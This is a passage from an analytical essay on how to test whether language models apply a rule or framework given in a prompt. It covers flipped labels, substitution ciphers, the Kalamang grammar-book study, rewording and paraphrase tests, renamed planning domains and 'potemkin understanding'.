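Flipped labels have the same weakness. "Give the opposite answer" is a short rule, and it divides reviews into the same two groups as the default. The clinic's formula, by contrast, ranks claimants in an order that is neither the default nor its reverse. Success with flipped labels shows that a prompt can override the model's default, which uptake often requires, but not that the model can apply a complex rule.

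Further training can make overriding harder. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions trained to follow instructions. PaLM's score fell as low as 31% under flipped labels, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction training strengthened both the ability to learn labels from examples and the reliance on the ordinary meaning of words, but strengthened the reliance more. This can't be true of all instruction training, because text-davinci-002 had also learned to follow instructions and flipped most of its answers.

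*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), reports that task recognition and task learning compete while a model trains. Models in which this competition was stronger were worse at in-context learning.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot override what labels mean. After eight demonstrations with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label on about 52% of sentiment questions, which is close to chance. The paper's headline override rate of exactly zero is uninformative, because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no prediction can match both. The prompts also kept an ordinary instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which conflicted with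 the demonstrations.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models in its tests, some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, learned flipped tasks from demonstrations. Its measure was improvement, which a model can show without flipping most of its answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to flip its labels than to take on a persona. Most likely, overriding a default takes a lot of evidence and happens gradually. Eight demonstrations may be too few, and an evaluator who stops there could mistake slow learning for no learning.

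### Measuring learning with a substitution cipher

Even when the labels are arbitrary, a model can still recognise the task from the reviews. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) therefore disguises the inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. It uses two versions of a substitution cipher, which replaces words with other words.

In the reversible version, each word has one fixed replacement. In the example below, "love" always becomes "window" and "hate" always becomes "river". The irreversible version replaces the same words, but each occurrence gets a new random replacement.

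| Original | Reversible cipher | Irreversible cipher | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love this kettle | I window this kettle | I river this kettle | positive |
| I hate this lamp | I river this lamp | I window this lamp | negative |
| We love the colour | We window the colour | We window the colour | positive |
| We hate the smell | We river the smell | We river the smell | negative |
| They love it | They window it | They river it | ? |

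Both disguised columns look like nonsense to a casual reader. But in the reversible column, "window" appears only in positive reviews, so a model can work out that the last review is positive. In the irreversible column, "river" appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so the demonstrations don't help the model label the last review.

The method then runs as follows:

1. Choose a share of the vocabulary to disguise. If the share is tiny the cipher hardly matters, and if it is close to everything the task becomes impossible under both versions.
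2. Swap words only with words of similar frequency, because models handle common words better than rare ones.
3. Pick demonstrations that contain the disguised words of the test question, so that the model has a chance to learn them.
4. Ask the same questions under both ciphers and subtract:

estimated learning = accuracy (reversible) − accuracy (irreversible)

The undisguised words and recognition of the task should help the model about equally in both conditions, so their effects should cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. With 60% of the vocabulary in the cipher and 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B classified Amazon reviews with 72.3% accuracy under the reversible cipher and 64.7% under the irreversible one, which gives an estimate of 7.6 points. With 50 demonstrations, the estimate was 10.1 points.

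Across four models and four datasets, the gap with 20 demonstrations ranged from −0.5 to +9.5 points and was positive in 13 of the 16 combinations. It was no larger for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 8 billion, even though size had a strong effect in the label experiments. Fang and colleagues argue that a small gap need not mean weak learning, because the cipher makes every task harder. That seems right. A gap shows that some learning took place, but its size is weak evidence of how much a model would learn from an ordinary prompt.

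The model may also not be decoding anything. It could label the last review in the example by associating "window" with "positive", without decoding "window" as "love". Fang and colleagues looked for signs of decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. At points in the text just before a disguised word, they compared how highly the model ranked the original word and its replacement. The replacement rose relative to the original as examples accumulated under the reversible cipher, but there was no trend under the irreversible one. They describe the evidence as promising but weak.

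An evaluator could use the same subtraction to test whether a model has adopted a framework. One prompt would contain 20 clinic decisions that all follow the clinic's formula. The other would contain the same claimants and terms, but each decision would follow a randomly chosen formula. If the model does equally well on new cases after both prompts, it has learned nothing from the clinic's formula.

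### Explanations and examples in a grammar book

In all these experiments, the model learns from examples, while a framework in a prompt usually comes with explanations. The closest test of explanations uses a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia that linguists documented only recently and that barely appeared in models' training data. Like a framework, a grammar book gives general rules that apply to cases it doesn't contain. Tanzer and colleagues had reported that a model with the whole book in its prompt could translate between Kalamang and English. The book's roughly 500 pages include more than a thousand translated example sentences as well as the explanations.

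In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two kinds of material and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation. Parallel sentences are the example sentences with their translations, and a gloss adds the meaning and grammatical role of each word.

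| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Parallel sentences | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Parallel sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored only 0.7 points higher than the glossed sentences, and for translation into English it scored 0.3 points lower than the plain parallel sentences. The explanations, which make up more than four fifths of the book's text, scored worse on their own than even a bare word list. They were 8.2 points below the parallel sentences into Kalamang and 7.2 points below them into English.

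The explanations roughly doubled the score of a prompt with no material. In translation into Kalamang, a prompt with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than one with the plain parallel sentences, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this apparent benefit of the explanations to vocabulary. Scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the prompt, and the explanations added no significant benefit beyond that. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the model already partly knew. Adding the whole book lowered the score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2.

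The model could use grammatical information for other tasks, so the effect of an explanation depends on the task as well as on the explanation's form. When the model had to pick the genuine Kalamang sentence over a version with its words out of order, the best prompt combined the parallel sentences with a structured list of the language's grammatical features. The model scored up to 3 points higher with this prompt than with the parallel sentences alone.

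Translation requires knowing hundreds of words, which an explanation of word order can't supply, while the clinic's formula requires only two numbers per claimant. The Kalamang results are therefore weak evidence about a one-line rule. They are stronger evidence about a long code or policy manual with many defined terms, where a model might learn more from the worked cases than from the principles. The results also come from only one fairly small model from 2024.

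The experimental design applies here better than the scores do. If a prompt contains both an essay and past decisions, good answers don't show that the essay had any effect. An evaluator can test the model with the essay alone, the decisions alone, both, and neither. The test should include cases that can be settled only by the essay's reasons, such as that of the claimant who once turned down a place the clinic had offered. If the essay makes no difference even in those cases, the model is relying on the decisions.

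### How far the early results still hold

The broadest recent test, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Its nine tasks used strings and symbols with as little natural language as possible, so that the models had to rely on the prompt. One task was to judge whether a string of ones and zeros contained an even number of zeros, and another was to check whether a list of moves led out of a maze. De Wynter uses a standard definition from learning theory, under which a system has learned a task only if its errors stay low on inputs drawn from a different distribution than its examples.

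Some prompts replaced the words of the instruction with random ones. With few demonstrations this did great harm, and on average GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with nonsense instructions and 57% with a proper description. As the number of demonstrations approached 100, the nonsense prompts nearly caught up. De Wynter gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If *p* is the instruction, *e*₁ to *e*ₖ are the demonstrations and *Y* is the event that the model answers correctly, then, leaving out the term for the new input,

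P(*Y* | *p*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ) ∝ P(*p* | *Y*) × P(*e*₁ | *Y*) × … × P(*e*ₖ | *Y*) × P(*Y*)

The instruction contributes one factor and the demonstrations contribute *k*. If each is about equally informative, the instruction hardly matters once *k* is large.

Webson and Pavlick's finding supports a narrower claim, that the wording of an instruction can stop mattering when plenty of examples show what to do. It doesn't show that models ignore instructions when they have little else to go on. For frameworks, the danger is a prompt whose stated rule and examples disagree. If a clinic changed its formula but left 50 old decisions in the prompt, the model might well follow the old decisions instead of the new formula.

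The models also learned less than their best scores suggest. Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than most users supply. It fell as test inputs became less like the demonstrations, most of all with prompts that asked for written steps. Average scores on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 points, from 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string to 63% for checking routes through a maze. In half the tasks, simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real form of learning but not a robust one, because models follow statistical regularities in the prompt more than the relations that define the task. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) likewise supports the view that models run something like an algorithm on their examples, with significant limits.

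For a framework, this means that success on cases resembling the demonstrations is weak evidence.

There is less evidence for the finding about invalid reasoning. De Wynter also scrambled the worked steps inside the demonstrations, and average accuracy dropped to about 23%, which agrees with the 2022 result for irrelevant steps. This doesn't test steps that are relevant but wrong, which is the case that matters for a framework whose rules look mistaken.

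By late 2026 all the models in these experiments are old. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which produce long written reasoning before they answer, because researchers can't control that reasoning. De Wynter conjectures that they would do better on these tasks but still be brittle and inconsistent on complex ones. An evaluator shouldn't apply the percentages to a current model, but rerunning the experiments on one takes little work, since each needs only a few altered copies of the same prompt.

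## Tests that reword the framework or the question

In a *rewording test*, an evaluator rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, asks again and counts how many answers change. A model that works from the meaning should answer as before. Most published rewording tests reword the question, but an evaluator can learn more about whether a model has adopted a framework by rewording the framework.

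### Two parts of the prompt to reword

Suppose the clinic's prompt ends with "Who should get the free place, A or B?" An evaluator could change this to "One place is left. Should we give it to A or to B?" and leave the formula alone. The word "weight" would still be in the prompt, so a model that copies vocabulary could write that A's claim carries the greater weight. It would choose A both times, and the test would not detect the copying.

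The evaluator could also keep the question and reword the rule:

| Change | The rule as the model reads it |
|---|---|
| None | Weight = years waited × 2^(earlier refusals). The greatest weight gets the place. |
| Synonym | Standing = years waited × 2^(earlier refusals). The greatest standing gets the place. |
| Misleading term | Urgency score = years waited × 2^(earlier refusals). The greatest urgency score gets the place. |
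| Invented word | Brell = years waited × 2^(earlier refusals). The greatest brell gets the place. |
| No technical term | Take the years each person has waited and double that number once for every time the clinic has refused them. The person with the largest result gets the place. |

B should get the place in every version, so a model that applies the rule has no reason to change its answer when only the terms change. "Urgency score" suggests triage, so a model that responds to the terms might choose A under that name and B under "brell", which would be direct evidence that the name affected the choice. The version without a technical term has no distinctive vocabulary to copy, so it is much harder for a reply to sound faithful to the framework without following the rule.

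Invented words are safer than synonyms because familiar words keep their old meanings. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how models handle new Korean words, found that giving a model the correct definition of a familiar word does not easily change its prior analysis of that word. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, uses made-up words so that models can't answer from memorised knowledge. A program builds these words from the letter patterns of existing ones, and a filter removes real English words and unpronounceable strings.

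### Counting the answers that change

Evaluators can measure the effect of rewording in several ways. Here a "right" answer is the one the framework implies.

- The *paired accuracy gap* is accuracy with the original wording minus accuracy with the new wording, on the same items.
- The *flip share* is the share of items on which the answer changes.
- The *spread* is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across several wordings.
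- The *worst case* is the share of items that the model gets right under every wording.

These can give very different impressions of the same results. Suppose a model decides 100 invented clinic cases, each with two claimants, before and after an evaluator rewords the formula:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 66 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 12 |

The model gets 80 cases right before the rewording and 74 after, a gap of 6 points. But 14 cases go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right, so 22 answers change. The model is right under both wordings in only 66 cases.

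McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a paired gap could be due to chance. It ignores the cases that didn't change and compares the losses with the gains:

(14 − 8)² / (14 + 8) = 36 / 22 ≈ 1.6

The statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the 6-point gap isn't significant. With three times as many cases in the same proportions, the statistic would be 324 / 66, or about 4.9, and the same gap would be significant. The test also doesn't measure how many answers changed. If the model had lost 11 cases and gained 11, the statistic would be zero even though 22 answers had changed.

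Those flips may be due to chance rather than the wording, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on every case, two runs of an unchanged prompt will disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, whereas a model that is always right on 80 cases and always wrong on the other 20 will never disagree with itself. Both models have an accuracy of 80%, so the evaluator has to run the original prompt again and count how many answers change. If about 22 do, the rewording has had no visible effect.

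Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compared to What?* that rerunning a prompt and rewording it control for different things. They made four kinds of change to 100 medical cases, including swapping the patient's gender and making the style more colourful, and asked two Llama models for three decisions about each case. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, model and decision, the change affected the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did, but it had more effect than a paraphrase in only 2 of those 14. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an evaluator who changes the facts of a case and sees a different answer should first find out how often rewording alone changes it.

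### Reworded questions

Rewording tests first became well known for very large effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. Its tool, FormatSpread, searches possible formats for those with the highest and lowest accuracy. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points between equivalent formats. The median spread was much smaller, at 7.5 points across 53 tasks and several models. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points and the median was 6.4.

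Much of this variation may have come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted whichever permitted answer a model gave the highest probability, without reading a written reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared that kind of scoring with using a judge model that read the reply and checked it against the correct answer. Seven models answered the same questions under 12 templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge model.

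An evaluator may not need a judge model to avoid this problem. Hua and colleagues found that, on a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Clinic cases are even easier to score, since a program only has to find the name of the chosen claimant, and a person can read the replies where the program finds no name or several.

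Better scoring doesn't remove the whole effect. Human annotators checked 300 of the questions under all 12 templates, and on 73% of them the model was either right every time or wrong every time, which Hua and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness. On the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose their most probable next word. On the hardest set, graduate-level science questions, the share was 48%.

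Average accuracy can stay level while so many answers change because a wording that hurts one item may help another. Suppose one wording of the clinic's question leads a model to get case 1 right and case 2 wrong, and another wording does the reverse. Accuracy is 50% under both, so the spread is zero, yet both answers flipped. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, measures how much of the sensitivity an average conceals in this way:

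interaction share = 1 − (spread of the averages / average spread on single items)

In the example, the spread of the averages is 0 and the spread on each item is 1, so the interaction share is 100%. If one wording were best for every item, the share would be 0%. It averaged 54% across 11 datasets and four small models that Sadrieh had trained, so comparing the average scores of the best and worst wordings missed more than half of the sensitivity. The share was lower in the larger model of each family and may be lower still in frontier models. Either way, an evaluator should report flips as well as averages.

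In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded the questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters answered about 600 school science questions. Each model paraphrased the questions for the other, while the answer options stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Most of the changed answers went from right to wrong, but a fair number went the other way.

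Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised some of the original questions. That would fit the results, but so would paraphrases that were worse questions than the originals. The automatic checks confirmed that each paraphrase existed, differed from the original and wasn't much shorter, but they didn't compare meanings. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or dropped information. Some errors also seemed to come from the strict answer format.

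Current models are far more stable on simple tasks but still not perfectly so. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions, all easy for people. They ran each question six times. If a model is right *c* times out of *n*, the estimated chance that *k* runs are all right is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

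where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. A model that is right five times out of six has a one-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is 5 / 15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 responses are right. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

Some fall is inevitable, because a model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 responses in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

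The 86% is a rough guide to how models would handle a reworded framework. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the benchmark is harder than everyday use. Their variants rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture, and some of these edits change the correct answer. Frameworks are usually text, but 73% of the wrong answers came from visual mistakes. On families of text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

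In 8% of the study's wrong responses, the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. These errors resemble recall. Models also tended to fail on the same variant, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. When nearly every model fails one rewording of a framework, the evaluator should reread that rewording before attributing the failure to the models.

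Scores also depend on how much reasoning the model writes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the mathematical and rule-following families when it wrote less, again with all 16 responses required to be right. An evaluator should therefore test a model at the reasoning setting used in practice.

### Reworded rules

Experiments on planning come closest to rewording a framework. A planning problem defines the possible actions and what each one requires and changes, and the model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. These rules count as a framework here because they determine whether a plan is valid. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems in eight domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. They then replaced every name of an action, relation or object with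 a random string.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

This evidence is unusually clean because replacing names mechanically can't alter the rules and a program checked every plan, so neither a faulty paraphrase nor rigid scoring explains the losses. GPT-4.1 solved no problems without meaningful names. GPT-5 clearly used the names, but it also solved 152 problems where only the structure of the rules could guide it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell so little that sampling noise might explain part of the difference, though the model wrote considerably more reasoning when the names were random.

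Random names didn't fully rule out recall, however. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, such as the puzzle game Sokoban from the pattern of pushing boxes around a grid. In the four domains it never recognised, it still solved only seven fewer problems than before, so recognition can't explain most of its success. An evaluator who disguises Kant's ethics with invented words should expect similar recognition, because a rule about acting only on principles that everyone could follow is recognisable under any name.

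The same approach can show how performance changes as more of the words become unfamiliar. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in a block-stacking domain and kept the rules the same. Valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every term renamed. The model produced more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow at that point, but it never refused to answer.

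Planning rules are more explicit than most moral or legal frameworks, and a model needs many correct steps to finish a plan. The clinic's formula takes one short calculation per claimant, so its results might depend less on which terms are used. An essay about fairness might depend on them more, because it uses terms for some of what a formula does with numbers. Both predictions would need to be tested.

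### Paraphrases that change the rule

Unlike mechanical renaming, ordinary paraphrasing can change the meaning. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as two pieces of language with the same meaning, and notes that sameness often depends on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" mean the same thing only if the club is a nightclub. Changing "earlier refusals" to "offers refused" in the clinic's rule would change the rule, because it would then count the times a claimant turned the clinic down.

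Mistakes in the arithmetic are easier to miss. For example, a paraphrase might tell the model to multiply the years waited by twice the number of refusals. B's result is still 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, and A's falls from 1 to 0, so B still wins. But claimant E has waited five years without a refusal. The original formula gives E a weight of 5 and ranks E above B, while the faulty paraphrase gives E zero and ranks B first. An evaluator who had checked the paraphrase only on A and B would miss the error and mark the model wrong for applying the faulty rule correctly.

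Evaluators can check a reworded framework more strictly than reworded ordinary text. Two wordings of a framework are equivalent, for the purposes of a test, if they give the same verdict in every case. For a formula, the evaluator can write each version as a short program and compare the two across all 26,565 pairs of different claimants. An essay can't be checked so completely, but the evaluator can give each version to different readers, have them decide the same cases, and drop any wording that leads to different verdicts.

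Where an exact check is impossible, researchers increasingly use several models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to rewrite 285 questions, with instructions to preserve the facts, the numbers and the order of the options. Two judge models from other developers then separately checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and changed the wording substantially. These checks left 262 questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a simpler precaution, telling the paraphrasing model to avoid negations. Judge models can miss the same errors as the model they are checking, so a person should still read a sample.

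### What a pass and a fail show

A model that always gives its default answer passes every rewording test. On the earlier set of 100 clinic cases, it would score 40% under every wording, with no flips and no spread. Sadrieh ran into a similar problem, because an item a model always gets wrong has no variation and looks perfectly robust. The thesis therefore also measures variation on only the items the model gets right under at least one wording.

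That filter isn't strict enough for frameworks, since it would keep the 40 cases in which the default is right by coincidence. Only the other 60 should count, because a model that always gives its default gets them all wrong under any wording, while a model that has adopted the formula gets nearly all of them right.

If a model keeps giving the formula's answer in those cases, whether the rule uses "weight", "brell" or no particular term, its answers evidently don't depend on the terms, so vocabulary copying is unlikely to explain them. The model could still be recalling the framework if it is famous, and the result covers only the kinds of case in the test. A pass is weaker evidence if the evaluator reworded only the question, because the framework's own terms were in every prompt.

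A failure on a reworded prompt is informative only after the evaluator has rerun the original prompt, checked the paraphrase and read the replies that the scoring program marked wrong. If the effect remains after these checks, the wording influenced the answers. The model may still be using the framework to some extent, as GPT-5 was when it solved planning problems written in random strings.

The answer a model switches to can show what went wrong if there are more than two options. With only A and B, every departure from the formula looks like a return to the default. Adding C, who has waited longest, helps distinguish between errors. A model that moves from B to A when "weight" is replaced with "brell" has probably gone back to treating the urgent case first. If it moves from B to C, it is probably still counting years but leaving out the refusals.

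## Explaining a framework and failing to apply it

A model that leaves out the refusals when it picks a claimant may still explain the clinic's formula perfectly. People who can explain a rule clearly can normally follow it too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it is unsafe to infer the same about language models, and they tried to measure how often the inference fails.

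In the first example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then failed to produce a rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

### Why an exam that works for people may not work for models

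No examiner can check a student's verdict on every possible poem, so examiners ask a few questions and infer the rest. The paper sets out when they are entitled to do so:

- An *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that takes any relevant text, such as a poem or a definition, and returns 1 if the text is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. Call the correct interpretation *c*.
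- *H* is the set of interpretations that people can have. It contains *c* and a fairly small number of misunderstandings. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
- A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* that rules out every human misunderstanding. If *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

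A person who answers a keystone correctly has understood the concept. The same exam is valid for language models if they can interpret the concept in the same ways people can, but it may fail if models can misunderstand it in ways that people never do.

For example, suppose E is the most urgent case at the clinic. E has waited five years with no refusals, D has waited one year with three refusals, and F has waited one year with one refusal.

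| Rule behind the answers | D or E? | F or E? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's formula | D (8 against 5) | E (2 against 5) |
| Longest wait | E | E |
| Most urgent case | E | E |
| Years plus refusals | E (4 against 5) | E (2 against 5) |
| Most refusals | D | F |

If people only ever replace the formula with one of the three rules in the middle rows, the choice between D and E is a keystone, because only a person using the formula would pick D. A model that favours the claimant with the most refusals also picks D, and so passes, but it then picks F over E. In the paper's terms, the model has potemkin understanding, and its answer about F is a *potemkin*.

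The argument is valid, but it treats an interpretation as a fixed function, so it doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. On a strict reading, a poet who miscounts one line doesn't understand haikus. Models' answers also vary from run to run, so a model that gives a correct definition and then a wrong answer may have made a mistake despite understanding the concept.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

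The experiment used definitions as keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the models' definitions themselves and found 94.2% of them correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they counted its mistakes on three further tasks involving that concept.

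| Task | What the model had to do | Share wrong | Published "potemkin rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example is a true instance | about 28% | 0.55 |
| Generate | Write an instance that meets extra constraints | 40% | 0.40 |
| Edit | Change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance | 40% | 0.40 |

The last two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate. A coin toss would get half of those questions right, so doubling makes a rate of 1 equal to chance. The rates for generating and editing are plain shares of wrong answers, so some critics were mistaken to halve all three published rates. Two models failed every time at generating examples in game theory, which gave them a rate of exactly 1.00 with a standard error of zero.

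It is less clear how much of this is failure to apply a concept. The generation prompts added constraints unrelated to the concept, such as requiring a poem to include the word "gravity" or every number in a game's payoff table to be different. A model could build a valid zero-sum game and still fail for repeating a number. Across the models, failure rates for generating ranged from 22% to 100% in game theory and from 0% to 27% for psychological biases. The editing figure also mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits.

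Some of the classification errors on biases may be differences of judgement. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists. Whether a worried boyfriend's post shows "naive cynicism", for example, is debatable. The models disagreed with the majority on 31% to 41% of these questions, compared with error rates of 9% to 27% in game theory, where the answers are definite. The game theory range is probably the better guide to the gap between explaining a concept and applying it, and it is still far too high to treat a correct definition as proof of correct use.

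### Asking a model to judge its own examples

A model can fail to apply a concept because it has a wrong but stable idea of it, or because it has no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. Then, in a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance of the concept.

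On average, the models contradicted themselves on 11% of the examples, which the paper doubles to get an "incoherence" score of 0.22. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its examples, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, on less than 2%.

This self-consistency test needs no answer key, so it is attractive for frameworks where people might dispute the key, such as an essay on fairness. For the clinic, an evaluator could ask a model to invent two claimants where the one with the shorter wait should get the place, and then ask in a fresh conversation who should get it. But a model can pass while being wrong. If it adds refusals to years both when it invents the case and when it decides it, its two answers will agree. Gemini 2.0 was inconsistent on only 8% of its game-theory examples, yet it was one of the two models that never generated a game to specification.

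The second procedure also has models grade themselves, on a wider range of subjects:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. The procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each question, and then rewrites each answer to contain a subtle error.
4. In a separate query, it grades both versions. Marking its own answer wrong, or the version with the planted error right, counts against it.

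The resulting rate is 0.62. This figure is again doubled, so the models disagreed with the expected grade 31% of the time. The paper calls this a lower bound on misunderstanding. If a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and both show a misunderstanding. If it approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the mistake, so the true rate can only be higher.

That reasoning holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model that tries to plant an error but accidentally leaves the answer correct will lose a point for grading it correctly. A model that approves everything will be wrong half the time and score 1.0 after doubling, however well it knows the subject. Lenient grading or failed attempts to plant errors could explain the o3-mini result, since that model almost never rejected its own examples but disagreed with 33% of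 the expected grades here. The 31% is better read as a rate of disagreement than as a minimum rate of misunderstanding.

### What people would score

Mancoridis and colleagues describe potemkins as patterns of answers that no human would give, but they didn't test people on the tasks. They respond to the worry that people might also fail by giving examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Because they picked the examples for that purpose, the examples show that such mistakes occur but not how common they are.

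People also memorise definitions, and many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a payoff table. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines the concept and then misapplies it is making a mistake students also make. The paper partly concedes this with its example of a student who can state the quadratic formula but hasn't yet used it. A further analysis required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and the models then did only modestly better on ten further questions. This is a good answer to the complaint that one definition is too little evidence, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

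Guessing the human score is risky, as a dispute over another comprehension test shows. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) gave seven models and 400 people short statements about, for example, who had kissed whom, then asked whether a particular person was kissed. People did better than the models, with a reported accuracy of 90%. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 120 new participants. Accuracy was 85.2% for those who could look back at the statement and 73.0% for those who saw the question only after the statement had gone.

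Rakshit and colleagues attribute the gap between 90% and 85.2% to attention checks, such as asking whether a red door is red, which the original score included. But those checks made up only 5% of the trials. Perfect answers to them would raise 85.2% to about 86%, leaving most of the gap unexplained.

They also found errors in the scoring of the models. New human judges read 840 longer replies, and at least 80% of them agreed that 191 replies the original study had marked wrong were right and that 54 it had marked right were wrong. Some of the disputed questions had no obvious answer. For example, if Mary kissed Alice, many people assume that Alice kissed her back, but the answer key did not allow that inference. The labels on the Reddit posts are open to the same doubt.

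After the correction, people who could reread the text still beat every model in the original study. They seem the fairer comparison, because a model has the whole text in front of it. The newer o1-mini and GPT-5 got everything right, though. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* argues that larger models still don't comprehend language as people do. It also objects to the kind of evidence Rakshit and colleagues drew from one older model's probabilities, because a model can assign one form a lower probability without recognising it as wrong.

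Without a human baseline, the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways humans don't is unproven, but an evaluator doesn't need that claim. A clinic manager who wants to know whether a model will apply the formula learns little from the model's explanation of it, whether or not a new clerk's explanation would be more informative.

### Whether newer models still do it

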